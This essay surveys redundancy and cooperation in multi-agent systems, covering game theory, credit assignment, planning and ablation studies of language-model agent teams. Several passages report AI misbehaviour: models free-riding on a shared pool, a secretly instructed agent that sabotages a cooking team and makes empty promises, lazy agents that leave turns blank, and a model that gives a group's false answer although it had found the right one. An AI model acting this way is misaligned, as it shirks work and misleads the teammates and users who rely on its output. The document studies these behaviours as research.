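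The proof assumes that nobody expects a loss. Suppose each contributor has a 15 per cent chance of crashing after it has paid. A fourth contributor then makes the difference between success and failure about 28 per cent of the time, which is worth 1.1 to it, slightly more than its cost. Four contributors are now an equilibrium, and the task survives the removal of any one of them. At a 10 per cent chance of crashing, being the fourth contributor is worth only 0.87, so an agent would rather not contribute. Self-interested agents may therefore provide a spare, but only if crashes are common enough.

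### Reserves that step in after a loss

The result also changes if idle agents can see who is working and join before the deadline. Suppose three of the five agents start and one crashes. Either idle agent now gains by joining, because it gets 3 instead of 0. If the group has agreed which idle agent should step in first, that agent joins and the task succeeds. The group's success is then robust to removal, although only three agents work at any time. The replacement gets 3 instead of the 4 it would have got without the crash, so the no-loss version still fails.

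But a reserve that fills every empty place also covers for agents that choose not to work. A contributor could skip its turn, let the reserve replace it and get 4 instead of 3. The group can prevent this with a rule that the reserve replaces only agents that are gone. An agent that skips its turn must then do the work itself or get nothing. The rule works only if the others can tell a crashed agent from an idle one, and an agent that could fake a crash would have a reason to do so.

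Without an agreed order, each idle agent would prefer the other to step in. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) analyses this situation as a choice of how long to wait, where delay makes the outcome worse but someone else may volunteer first.

Reserve agents may also lack practice. Pradhan and Wu, in *On the relationship between response probability and redundancy*, simulated agents that get a turn to act in order of willingness until enough of them have acted. With 100 agents and a task that needs 45, the same 45 did all the work if every agent always responded. When each responded with a probability between about 0.3 and just under 0.6, all 100 gained experience over 1,000 repetitions.

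In another of their simulations, 14 of 100 travellers had to set up camp each night, and each became faster with practice. A response probability of 0.1 gave the best average speed, but average speed doesn't show whether enough travellers helped. At that probability, at least 14 turn up only about one night in eight. A probability of 0.5 spreads experience more slowly but makes it almost certain that at least 14 turn up.

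### The volunteer's dilemma

When k = 1, the task is the volunteer's dilemma, which Diekmann (1985) introduced in *Volunteer's Dilemma* as a model of social traps. One volunteer is enough, and everyone would rather someone else did it. The game has n pure equilibria, one for each possible volunteer, but a group usually can't reach any of them without coordination (Diekmann, 1993).

Identical agents that can't coordinate may all act at random with the same probability. Let q be the chance that an agent does nothing. An agent that acts gets b − c for certain. An agent that does nothing gets b unless all n − 1 others also do nothing, so it expects b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). In equilibrium the two must be equal, since otherwise every agent would prefer one choice to the other. This gives

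qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, and so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that nobody acts is qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)), which rises with n. The table uses c/b = 0.25 and also shows what happens if one agent disappears.

| Agents at the start | Chance that a given agent acts | Chance that nobody acts | Same, after one agent disappears unnoticed | Same, after the others notice and adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 25% | 0% |
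| 5 | 29% | 18% | 25% | 16% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% | 25% | 21% |

An unnoticed loss always raises the risk of failure to c/b, because the remaining n − 1 agents each still do nothing with probability q. If they notice and adjust, success becomes slightly more likely than before the loss, even for the group of ten, where the change is too small to show after rounding.

Each agent's average payoff is b − c for any n, since it would get that by acting for certain. The group is therefore robust to removal in the no-loss sense, on average and provided the others adjust, but only because the agents were already failing to benefit from one another. With b = 4 and c = 1, ten agents get an average total of 30, whereas they would get 39 if they named one volunteer.

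Naming a volunteer removes the guesswork about who will act but makes the group depend on that agent. A list of deputies avoids that dependence if each deputy acts only when everyone above it on the list has gone. Choosing one agent from among several volunteers is not enough, because the chance that nobody acts still rises with the size of the group, as Bergstrom (2012) showed in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*.

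Some concern for the others may not be enough either. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* extends the model to tasks that need several volunteers and finds that the problem persists even among close relatives. But *Let George Do It* observes that large groups that have overcome it are easy to find. The equilibrium describes identical strangers who choose once and cannot talk, whereas many real groups have leaders, rotas or a shared past.

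### Fines and repeated play

A fine for not contributing that is larger than the cost of contributing, c, makes every agent contribute whether or not it is pivotal, so the task can have spare contributors. But if imposing the fine is costly to the agent that does it and benefits everyone, the group faces another volunteer's dilemma. Diekmann's 1993 paper lists the punishment of norm violations among the model's applications.

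*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether language models would contribute and punish. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60 per cent and was then split equally. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions could spend a token to take three tokens from another member or to give that member one.

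The researchers counted an agent as a free rider in any round in which it contributed five tokens or fewer. The free-riding rate was 69 per cent for o1-mini and 51 per cent for o1-preview, two early reasoning models from OpenAI, and zero for four models without reasoning training: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. Reasoning alone does not explain the difference, because o3-mini's rate was 7 per cent at its low reasoning setting, zero at medium and 30 per cent at high. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

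Three of the four cooperative models almost always joined the group with sanctions. But they rewarded often and hardly ever punished, whereas people in an earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded. The game has no contribution threshold, and when all seven agents share one pool, each gets back only about 0.23 of every token it gives. The results therefore show how willing the models were to free-ride, not how they behave when a task has more contributors than it needs.

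Repeating the task can also keep spare contributors. Suppose four of the five agents contribute in every round to the task that needs three, and everyone stops for good if one of the four skips a round. A contributor that skips gets 4 once and then nothing, instead of 3 in every round. It has no reason to skip if the next round counts at least a quarter as much as the present one.

But a crash would trigger the same shutdown, as it did among the holders of a shared secret, so the spare contributor would protect nothing. A one-round shutdown does less damage and still deters skipping if the next round counts at least a third as much as the current one. Agents must also be able to see that a partner skipped. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the agents' labels every round, so no agent could build a reputation with the others.

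Watching for free riders can itself reduce a team's output. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, placed four copies of GPT-5.4 mini in a cooking game and secretly instructed one to misbehave about 30 per cent of the time. Telling the others to identify whoever was causing a breakdown helped in the hardest case, but reduced the output of teams with no culprit by 37.5 per cent. When the culprit promised to do a job and then did something else, its teammates took on the work themselves in 48 per cent of their corrective messages. This kept the kitchen going, but it would have given a self-interested agent a good reason to keep making empty promises.

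### Why more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the facilities less secure. Guards may shirk if they expect their colleagues to respond. A larger force is also more likely to include someone who works for the attackers. If each guard has a 1 per cent chance of being an insider, the chance of having at least one is about 5 per cent with five guards and 18 per cent with twenty. Finally, an organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

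An insider who can defeat the whole force is a common-mode failure, a single fault that disables every component at once. Copies of a language model may also share faults. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that thirty copies debating hard multiple-choice questions gave no more variety of answers than a single copy.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75 per cent effective alone and loses 15 percentage points for each colleague added. Bunn's reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), changed one assumption, so that each added colleague multiplies a guard's effectiveness by 0.85. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming they succeed or fail independently.

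| Guards | Each colleague subtracts 15 points | Each colleague multiplies effectiveness by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn concluded that effectiveness in the second model declines eventually but never collapses. This holds up to fifteen guards, the most he plotted, where effectiveness is still 70 per cent, but with thirty it would be only about 18 per cent. With a multiplier of 0.95, effectiveness rises to nearly 100 per cent and stays there for much longer as guards are added. The case against adding guards therefore depends on how strongly they respond to one another, and Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data on this. He proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that facilities already stage, though guards who know a test is under way may shirk less than usual.

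The volunteer's dilemma supports a milder version of Sagan's warning. In its equilibrium, the probability of success falls as the group grows, but never below 1 − c/b (75 per cent in the example), because each agent would have a good reason to act if the others became much less likely to. If guards misjudge their colleagues, the probability can fall below that limit.

Bunn also gave reasons why extra guards might make each one more effective. Some guards at nuclear plants said that they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, but they might stand and fight if the force were larger. More staff also let a facility assign critical jobs to pairs, so that no insider is alone. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. In the simulation, insiders made security decline as the force grew, and shirking wasted effort and made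 the insider problem worse. Overconfidence did not cause a decline by itself. Because the simulation assumes Sagan's hypotheses, it tests whether they are consistent with each other, not whether real guards behave that way.

### Paying agents for what they add

The argument that a spare contributor will stop working depends on the private cost c. Software agents trained on a shared reward may have no such cost, since each gets the same score whether it works or not. With c = 0, a spare contributor is indifferent between working and stopping, like the holder of a spare share of a secret. An outcome with spare contributors can then be an equilibrium, but training gives them no reason to keep working.

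Wolpert and Tumer proposed difference rewards to make each agent's training signal depend on its own behaviour. As *The Trace Is the State* (2026) explains, the method replaces one agent's action with a fixed default. If G(z) is the team's score for the joint action z, agent i's reward is

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z with i's action replaced by the default).

With "do nothing" as the default, this is i's marginal contribution. Suppose a task is worth 12 to the team and needs two of its three agents. If all three work, each gets 12 − 12 = 0. If only two work, each of those two gets 12 − 0 = 12. The signal is therefore zero when every agent is replaceable, and becomes positive only once the spare has stopped working. If the team's score also drops by 1 for each agent that works, each agent gets −1 when all three work, so training pushes the team towards having no spare.

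A designer who wants a spare contributor can remove agents during training. If one of the three agents is removed at random in a fifth of the episodes, each agent works with a single partner in 2 out of 15 episodes. It gets 12 in each of those, an average of 1.6 per episode overall, which is more than a penalty of 1. If an agent is removed in only a tenth of the episodes, the average is 0.8, which is less than the penalty.

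Shapley values reward spare contributors even if no agent is ever missing. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit, describes them as a generalisation of rewards based on removing one agent. They average each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join, so three interchangeable workers share a reward of 12 equally and get 4 each. But the method also rewards spares that are not worth having. If each worker loses 1 by joining, an eleventh agent would still gain, because it would receive 12/11, although two agents can do the job. Calculating exact Shapley values also requires the score of every possible subset of the team, and each added agent doubles the number of subsets.

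In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried the removal method on pairs of language models solving mathematics problems. A Thinker wrote out its reasoning, and a Solver read it and gave the answer. The Thinker's reward was the pair's score minus the Solver's score when working alone, so a Thinker that made no difference got zero. The Solver could not be rewarded the same way, because removing the Solver would leave no answer to score.

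On MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, this reward beat a shared one for all four base models, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 75.4 to 77.6 per cent. But on the much smaller AMC23 test, accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B fell from 57.5 to 45.0 per cent. The method also needed extra computation, so the comparison slightly favours it.

A shared reward worked better than difference rewards in a team that writes reports on chest X-rays. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), three agents each describe one region of the image and a fourth combines their drafts. On a measure of how accurately the reports identified medical findings, the team scored 0.556 with a shared reward and 0.518 when each regional agent received a difference reward. The paper attributes this to the fourth agent never having learned to write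 a report with a draft missing. The change in score when a draft was removed therefore depended partly on how well the fourth agent handled unfamiliar input, not just on how much the draft contributed. Training that agent on incomplete sets of drafts might improve both the difference reward and the team's robustness, but the paper did not test this.

### Lazy agents

A lazy agent is one that learns to contribute little because its teammates already earn the shared reward. In a team of two, once one agent has learned a useful skill, the other's clumsy first attempts may lower the team's score, so training teaches it to avoid interfering. The team can still do the task without the lazy agent, but only because the other agent does nearly all the work.

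Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a team in which one agent planned a solution and another carried out the steps. Both received the same reward for a correct final answer. The researchers measured an agent's influence by hiding one of its messages from the model and recording how much the predictions for the next message changed. The second agent's influence rose briefly at the start of training and then fell towards zero. This agent often left its turn blank or copied what the planner had written.

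| Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained alone | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Team with the lazy agent | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Team after the repair | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Neither agent was penalised for its own effort. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the problem to a formula that divided the training signal by the number of turns in a conversation. If a short and a long conversation both reached the right answer, each turn in the short one usually had more effect on the model. Blank or copied turns tended to end conversations sooner, so training reinforced them. Zhang and colleagues removed the division, rewarded messages that influenced later steps and let the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. On AMC23, the smaller team scored 62.5 per cent with all three changes, 55.0 with the division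 left in and 52.5 without the reward for influence.

An agent that seems lazy may also have done the work and discarded the result. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave models a false answer and said that other AI systems had agreed on it. With two such peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100 to 43 per cent on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and from 100 to 23 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. Shehata and Li call this loafing, but when accuracy fell to 23 per cent, the model's written reasoning was still valid in 68 per cent of cases. It had often found the right answer but given the group's answer instead. Asking each agent to commit to an answer before it sees the others' would address this directly, whereas a reward for extra effort might not.

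## Two cooks who can each work alone

A lazy agent leaves the work to its partner, but two agents can also both work hard without ever helping each other if each could do the whole task alone. Tasks with required cooperation rule this out, because the group can complete them but no single member can. Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) studied these tasks in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*.

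If a task requires the two agents in a group to cooperate, both are necessary, because neither can do it alone. If each can do the task alone, neither is necessary. If only one can, the group depends on that agent, even though the task doesn't require cooperation.

### Why one agent may not be enough

In Zhang and Kambhampati's model, agents act one at a time, so no task needs two agents to lift something together. A task can still require cooperation, even when the agents are identical. Suppose two burglars in room 1 want to move a diamond to room 2. Taking the diamond locks the door, and the switch that unlocks it is in room 2. A lone burglar who takes the diamond is trapped, but two can succeed if one walks to room 2 first and presses the switch after the other takes the diamond.

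The burglars need each other because of a causal loop. A burglar's position determines whether it can take the diamond, taking the diamond locks the door, and the door limits where the burglar can go. Identical agents can also need each other because a step can't be undone. If two packages must go to different towns along one-way roads, a truck that has delivered one package can't come back for the other.

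Zhang and Kambhampati prove that, roughly, identical agents need each other only if some step cuts off other options or the task has a causal loop. Otherwise, any single agent can achieve the goal, so all the others could leave. A single agent can sometimes be enough even when one of these conditions is present. For example, one agent can still deliver both packages over one-way roads if they are going to the same town.

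In larger groups, a task can require cooperation without making any particular agent necessary. Any two of three burglars can steal the diamond, so the group is robust to the removal of one. But if one might disappear after the door has locked, the spare burglar has to wait in room 2, because in room 1 it would be trapped too. Conversely, a group of one expert and two novices may fail without the expert, even though the expert could do the task alone.

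Agents with different abilities may need each other because no single agent can do everything the task requires. A truck can't fly and may be confined to one city, and a rover may lack a camera. These limits matter only if the task requires the missing ability. A truck can deliver a package across town without a plane, for example.

Checking whether a task requires cooperation is PSPACE-complete, even if the designer knows that the group has a plan. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, though the time may grow exponentially. The proof takes any planning problem for one agent and adds a helper with a single action, which achieves the goal but only works after the first agent has taken one easy step. The pair can always succeed, but the helper can never succeed alone. The task therefore requires cooperation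 exactly when the first agent has no plan of its own, and deciding whether it has one is PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether a particular agent is necessary is at least as hard, because the group needs the helper in exactly the same cases.

In the 2016 version of the paper, Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati note that most of the tasks in a 2015 competition for multi-agent planners needed several agents only for efficiency. They warn that a planner could do well on such tests without being able to handle tasks that require cooperation.

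### Two kitchens and four trained agents

Tests of cooperation between people and AI agents can mislead in the same way. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) studies two kitchens from Overcooked, a cooking game that researchers often use for such tests. Two cooks deliver onion soup against the clock. Each soup needs three onions, some cooking time and a dish, and a cook can carry only one thing at a time. In one kitchen, the layout restricts the cooks' movement so that neither can make soup alone. In the other, either cook can do every step alone, but the pair can work faster if one passes onions to the other across a counter.

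The study tested four agents, called FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE, designed to work with unfamiliar partners. Their developers first trained a varied population of partners, then trained each agent to score as highly as possible with them. The methods, which first appeared between 2021 and 2023, differ mainly in how they make the partners varied. FCP uses ordinary self-play, MEP adds a reward for variety, HSP models human preferences, and COLE accounts for which agents cooperate badly with each other.

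Each agent played with a scripted cook, a copy of itself, a model that imitates human players, and people. Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 people, five for a pilot and 31 for the final study. Twenty-three of the 36 said they were unfamiliar with the game.

To measure cooperation, the researchers described the game in the style of STRIPS, a planning language. Every action has preconditions that must hold before it and effects that hold afterwards. They counted pairs of actions in which an effect of one cook's action met a precondition for the other cook's later action. For example, if one cook puts an onion on the counter, the other can pick it up.

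Such a pair counts as a constructive interdependence, or a helpful handover, only if the object contributes to a delivered soup, the giver does not get it back in the same state, and the receiver has not held it in that state before. The last two conditions exclude cases where the cooks just pass an object back and forth.

The table gives the averages for teams with a human partner.

| Agent | Score: optional / required | Helpful handovers: optional / required | Human attempts unanswered: optional / required |
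|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 / 57 | 1.9 / 11.4 | 70% / 38% |
| MEP | 50 / 44 | 0.9 / 8.7 | 82% / 40% |
| HSP | 41 / 61 | 1.4 / 12.1 | 81% / 41% |
| FCP | 23 / 35 | 1.0 / 7.1 | 98% / 37% |

Where cooperation was optional, the agents left 70 to 98 per cent of human attempts at it unanswered, compared with 37 to 41 per cent where the kitchen required it. But any action that could set up the partner's next step counted as an attempt. Putting an onion down just to free one's hands would have counted, so some of the unanswered attempts may not have been meant as cooperation.

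Scores and helpful handovers had a correlation of 0.81 in the kitchen that required cooperation and 0.19 in the kitchen where it was optional. The first correlation is high partly because neither cook can make soup alone, so every soup requires items to change hands, and all four teams averaged about one helpful handover for every five points. The second is more informative, because it means a good score in the optional kitchen is weak evidence that the cooks helped each other.

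Two copies of COLE scored 120 together in the optional kitchen, as did two copies of HSP, but the COLE pair made 10.2 helpful handovers and the HSP pair made 1.8.

The scripted cook put onions on the counter and left its partner to cook and serve them. COLE scored 36 with 0.60 helpful handovers, compared with about 4.4 under full cooperation. MEP scored 43 with 0.83 helpful handovers out of a possible 6.6. HSP and FCP accepted none of the scripted cook's offers and scored zero.

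One cook can make soup alone in that kitchen, so HSP and FCP did not need the scripted cook's help, yet they failed. As with the relay agents that always sent their messages through the same partner, the task allowed a robust solution, but the agents' policies were not robust. Biswas and colleagues did not test the agents without a partner, which would have shown whether they were unable to cook alone or the scripted cook was getting in their way.

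People rated their partners more favorably than one might expect from the handover counts. In the optional kitchen, they rated the statement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together 3.33 out of 5 on average, slightly above the neutral 3. Biswas and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on impressions alone. But counting handovers also misses some kinds of teamwork. Two cooks who kept out of each other's way and each filled their own pot would make no handovers, though a person might reasonably say they had worked together.

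### How training can discourage handovers

Biswas and colleagues attribute the lack of cooperation to the "shadowed equilibrium" problem, in which agents settle on working separately because they rarely explore cooperative strategies during training. Suppose, for example, that a lone cook earns 4 points, two cooks working separately earn 8 in total, and two cooks passing onions earn 10. If one tries to pass onions while the other works separately, the pair earns only 4.

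If the partner passes onions with probability p, passing earns 4 + 6p on average and working separately earns 8 − 4p. Passing is better only if p is above 0.4. Early in training, the partner may pass less often than that, and the agent then learns to pass less often too. Once both have learned to work separately, neither can raise the score by changing alone.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained FCP, MEP and HSP for five million time steps, adding 0.3 times a reward for constructive interdependence to the usual task reward. Helpful handovers increased throughout training, whereas they hardly changed under the usual reward alone. Task performance was about the same under both.

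The experiment shows that agents can learn to make more handovers without lowering their scores, but it does not show that the extra handovers were useful. An onion that one cook passes to another can count as a helpful handover even if the second cook could have fetched it just as quickly. The researchers also did not test whether the retrained agents responded to more offers from humans, or whether they could still cook alone.

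### Robots that plan for losing contact

A designer may instead want agents to depend on each other less. In *Planning Not to Talk*, Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2022) studied two robots that must each reach a target by passing through one of two narrow valleys. The lower valley is shorter for both, but the robots must not get too close to each other, so they need to communicate and take turns. The upper valley runs beside a lake, and if either robot falls in, the whole mission fails.

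If communication fails, each robot continues with an imaginary partner. It simulates what the other is probably doing, chooses a joint action from the shared plan and carries out its own part. This works best when the robots' movements depend little on each other. Karabag and colleagues measure that dependence by total correlation:

C = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X).

Here Xᵢ is agent i's path, X is all the agents' paths together, and H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable something is. C is zero if the agents' paths are statistically independent.

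For example, suppose the robots toss a shared coin to decide which of them takes the upper valley. Each robot's path has one bit of entropy, and so does the pair of paths, because either path determines the other. C is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Without communication, each robot would have to toss its own coin, and half the time they would choose the same valley. If robot 1 always takes the upper valley instead, C is 0 and losing communication does not affect their paths.

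Karabag and colleagues prove that a plan that succeeds with probability v when the agents can communicate succeeds with at least probability

v − √(1 − e^(−C))

when they cannot. This formula measures C in natural units, in which one bit is about 0.69. If v is 0.97 and C is 0.01, the agents are guaranteed at least an 87 per cent chance of success without communication.

The researchers then searched for a plan that balanced a high chance of success against the length of the route and the total correlation. The resulting plan sent the robots through different valleys and succeeded 97 per cent of the time in simulation, with or without communication. A plan made without considering communication failures sent both robots through the lower valley and succeeded 99 per cent of the time with communication and 82 per cent without. If communication either works for the whole trip or not at all, the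 more independent plan succeeds more often when communication fails on more than about 12 per cent of trips.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) applies a similar idea to learning agents. The method penalises agents for how strongly their actions depend on their observations, which include the effects of their partners' actions. The agents trained only with partners that behaved normally. In tests on the strategy game StarCraft II and a robot swarm, they coped better than agents trained by earlier methods when some partners turned against them, and they performed as well as before when every partner cooperated. But too strong a penalty might make an agent ignore useful offers, since those are observations too.

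A group can have low total correlation and still need every member to succeed. Both robots must reach their targets, so the mission fails if either is removed, however independently they travel. The remaining robot can still reach its own target, so the plan is robust in terms of that robot's success but not the group's.

Agents can also depend on each other completely while their total correlation is zero. Suppose one cook puts an onion on the counter every ten seconds and the other always picks it up. Their behaviour is fully predictable, so its entropy and total correlation are both zero. But if the second cook knows no other way to get onions, it cannot make soup without the first. Biswas and colleagues' measure would count all of these handovers if the onions ended up in delivered soup. Reducing total correlation therefore protects the group against lost messages, but not necessarily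 against lost agents.

### The case for designing around interdependence

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, argue that designers should support interdependence between people and robots instead of aiming only to make robots self-sufficient. They distinguish "hard" dependencies, where an agent lacks something it needs for its task, from "soft" ones, where help, such as a warning to watch one's step, is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable. In their experience, great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage this optional help.

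A rescue scenario in Biswas and colleagues' paper includes both kinds of dependency. Only a nurse can treat the victims, so the team has a hard dependency on the nurse. Treatment with a medical kit takes 20 time steps, or 100 if the room is on fire. A firefighter can speed up treatment by putting out the fire, but the nurse could treat the victims without this help.

Johnson and colleagues used their approach in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. A human operator remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot in tasks such as attaching a hose to a spigot. The team first tried to automate grasping the hose by replaying a recorded sequence of actions. This often failed because the robot could not check whether it was holding the hose. The team then let the operator see each action in advance and correct, repeat or skip it.

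Over five runs of the hose task, the team used about 50 of these scripts. Eight failed, but the operator and robot recovered every time. The team also kept a way to control the robot's arm one joint at a time. The operator used it for only about 1 per cent of arm commands, but the team would have failed three of the five runs without it.

The team won the competition with 52 of 60 possible points, ahead of the runner-up's 39. This is the team's own account of one success, so it cannot show how much of the lead came from coactive design. It also concerns recovering from errors rather than losing a partner. The robot could not recognise the hose by itself, and the team chose not to develop that ability because the operator could easily recognise it, so losing the operator would have ended the task.

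Help can also create new dependencies. In Johnson and colleagues' example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to navigate also needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

### Whether it matters if the soup is served

If only the score matters, the Overcooked results give little reason to call low interdependence a failure. With simulated human partners in the kitchen where cooperation is optional, MEP scored 140 with about one helpful handover, while COLE scored 100 with 7.5. Rewarding interdependence did not noticeably raise scores either. Working separately may be the right approach in this kitchen, just as coding agents may have good reason to keep to their own files.

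An agent that ignores its partner's offers, however, wastes the partner's time. A person who puts out onions that nobody uses may stop offering help. The agent may also miss a better plan. In the earlier example, passing onions earned 10 points and working separately earned 8. The table also shows what a cook earns if its partner is missing.

| What the cook can do | Score with a willing partner | Score with no partner |
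|---|---|---|
| Work separately only | 8 | 4 |
| Pass onions only | 10 | 0 |
| Pass onions, but work alone if the partner is missing | 10 | 4 |

Suppose the partner is missing with probability q. Cooks who only work separately earn 8 − 4q on average, and cooks who only pass onions earn 10 − 10q. Passing onions is better if q is less than one third. A cook who can switch earns 10 − 6q, which is at least as good as either alternative for every q. This assumes that the cook notices the absence immediately and that learning both methods has no drawback.

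Minimising dependence makes sense when failures are common, agents cannot detect them in time, or learning a backup plan takes too many resources. Interdependence is worth encouraging if agents gain from working together and each can still manage alone. With two such cooks, neither is needed to serve soup, but both have a reason to cooperate because they earn 2 points more together than separately. Their score would fall by 6 points if one were removed, so they are robust only if success means serving some soup rather than keeping the same score.

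Testing for this combination means running each agent both with a helpful partner and with none. For the runs without a partner, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz's *Autonomy Reconsidered* offers a measure called fulfillment, the proportion of an agent's possible courses of action that reach its goal without help. If a cook has 100 possible starting positions, each leading to one course of action, and 80 of those end with soup served, its fulfillment is 0.8. A thermostat that only has to keep a room cool can score the maximum of 1 because its goal is simple, so fulfillment is most useful for comparing agents on the same task. An agent with high fulfillment may still ignore every offer of help, which would show up only in the runs with a helpful partner.

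## Language-model teams that lose an agent

Developers of language-model teams usually divide a job among specialists instead of making each agent able to do the whole job alone. An orchestrator, itself a language model, splits the job into steps, calls a specialist for each step and passes the results along. The specialists are often copies of one model with different instructions and tools.

*PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) describes a team of agents that answers questions from public data. If a user asks how common high blood pressure is among American adults, one agent defines "adult" and "high blood pressure". A second finds a suitable dataset, a third writes and runs the analysis, and a fourth turns the results into a report. An orchestrator checks each stage and repeats it if something goes wrong.

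Each stage uses the output of the one before, so losing any of the five agents can stop the work. If each agent has a 5 per cent chance of failing and none can be replaced, the team finishes about 77 per cent of its jobs. Giving each of the four specialists a spare raises this to 94 per cent, assuming that failures are independent and the spares always take over in time. Most of the remaining risk comes from the orchestrator, which has no spare.

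*PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) compares the star-shaped design, which has an orchestrator, with two that don't, a chain and a mesh. In a chain, each agent does its step and hands the plan to the next, so the job stops if the agent holding the plan disappears. In a mesh, the agents vote on a plan and send their results to everyone, so the whole team knows the state of the work but has to exchange many more messages.

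### Two readings of the same drop in performance

Developers commonly test a design with ablations, in which they remove one component at a time. If performance falls, they conclude that the component was worth including.

Montazeri and colleagues removed each specialist in turn and left the orchestrator to do its job. They used 50 questions and five underlying models, and a separate language model compared the resulting reports with those of the full team. The full team won 76 to 100 per cent of comparisons with the team that lacked the analysis agent, depending on the underlying model, and 79.5 to 98 per cent with the team that lacked the agent that finds datasets. The researchers also count between 243 and 280 "instances" of complete failure after the loss of one of these two agents. They conclude that the specialists are not redundant.

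Fifty questions and five models give at most 250 reports for each missing agent, so the count of 280 cannot be a number of failed reports. The researchers took the counts from the judge's explanations, where the same failure may appear more than once.

With GPT-4o Mini, however, the full team won only 42 per cent of comparisons on factual consistency against the team without an analysis agent, so the smaller team was usually at least as good on this measure. The paper nevertheless treats the result as a sign that the model depended heavily on that agent for its facts.

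*Transforming Monolithic Foundation Models into Embodied Multi-Agent Architectures for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on InteractGen, a system that directs robots and people in an office. A Perceiver keeps track of the surroundings, a Planner breaks requests into steps, and an Assigner gives each step to a robot or a person. A Validator checks the assignments before they are carried out, and a Manager reviews what happened and asks for a new plan if necessary. When the researchers removed an agent, they added a short version of its instructions to the Assigner's.

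The full team completed 68 per cent of its tasks. This fell to 45 per cent without the Planner, 58 without the Perceiver, 60 without the Validator and 61 without the Manager. Even without the Planner, the team completed about two thirds as many tasks as before, so Sun and colleagues go too far in calling the five-agent design "structurally indispensable". They never removed the fifth agent, the Assigner, which may well be indispensable because every order passes through it.

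A drop of 23 percentage points when the Planner is removed shows that the Planner is worth including, but also that the team is vulnerable if it crashes. A perfect backup would look useless in an ablation, because removing it would change nothing. Difference rewards undervalue spare agents in the same way.

The two readings are compatible if we distinguish a role from the agent that fills it. An ablation removes the role permanently, while a resilience test removes the agent and lets the team find a replacement. A team can need a role without needing a particular agent to fill it, just as a hospital can replace one surgeon with another. Language-model agents are unusually easy to replace because a new call to the same model with the same instructions creates another agent for the role. However, the replacement lacks the knowledge the previous agent gathered during the job.

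InteractGen replaces people in a similar way. In one example, Eric spills some water and asks for tissues. The system asks Bob, who replies that he is out but has left tissues on his desk, so a robot with an arm fetches them instead. Bob was only partly absent, since he answered a message and left the tissues behind. If he had been removed entirely, the system would have had to find tissues somewhere else.

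### How MA-Mesh replaces an agent

Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, designed a repair system around this distinction. The orchestrator divides the job, writes a description of each role, and then attaches a small program, called a resilient proxy, to every agent. Agents send all their messages through these proxies instead of directly to each other.

A proxy treats its agent as failed if the agent doesn't answer within a time limit. If the agent does answer, the proxies of selected colleagues review the answer for problems from the perspective of their own roles. For example, when an architect designs a website, the proxy of the developer who builds the server checks that the design covers everything the server needs. The architect receives any criticism and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

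If the agent misses the time limit or keeps failing the reviews, a separate meta-agent creates a replacement. The replacement gets a revised role description and the original inputs, but none of the old agent's intermediate work, which might contain the error. The other agents continue with the same plan. Lee and colleagues call this replacement step role-based failover.

Lee and colleagues tested MA-Mesh by deliberately causing three kinds of fault. They terminated agents so that no answer came back, garbled the instructions agents received, and garbled the outputs agents sent to each other. Only the first fault removed agents. The table shows the average percentage of automated checks passed on 20 web-development tasks.

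| Fault | Full MA-Mesh | Without peer review | Without replacement | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 49.9 | 52.5 | 46.1 |
| Terminated agents | 54.0 | 52.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
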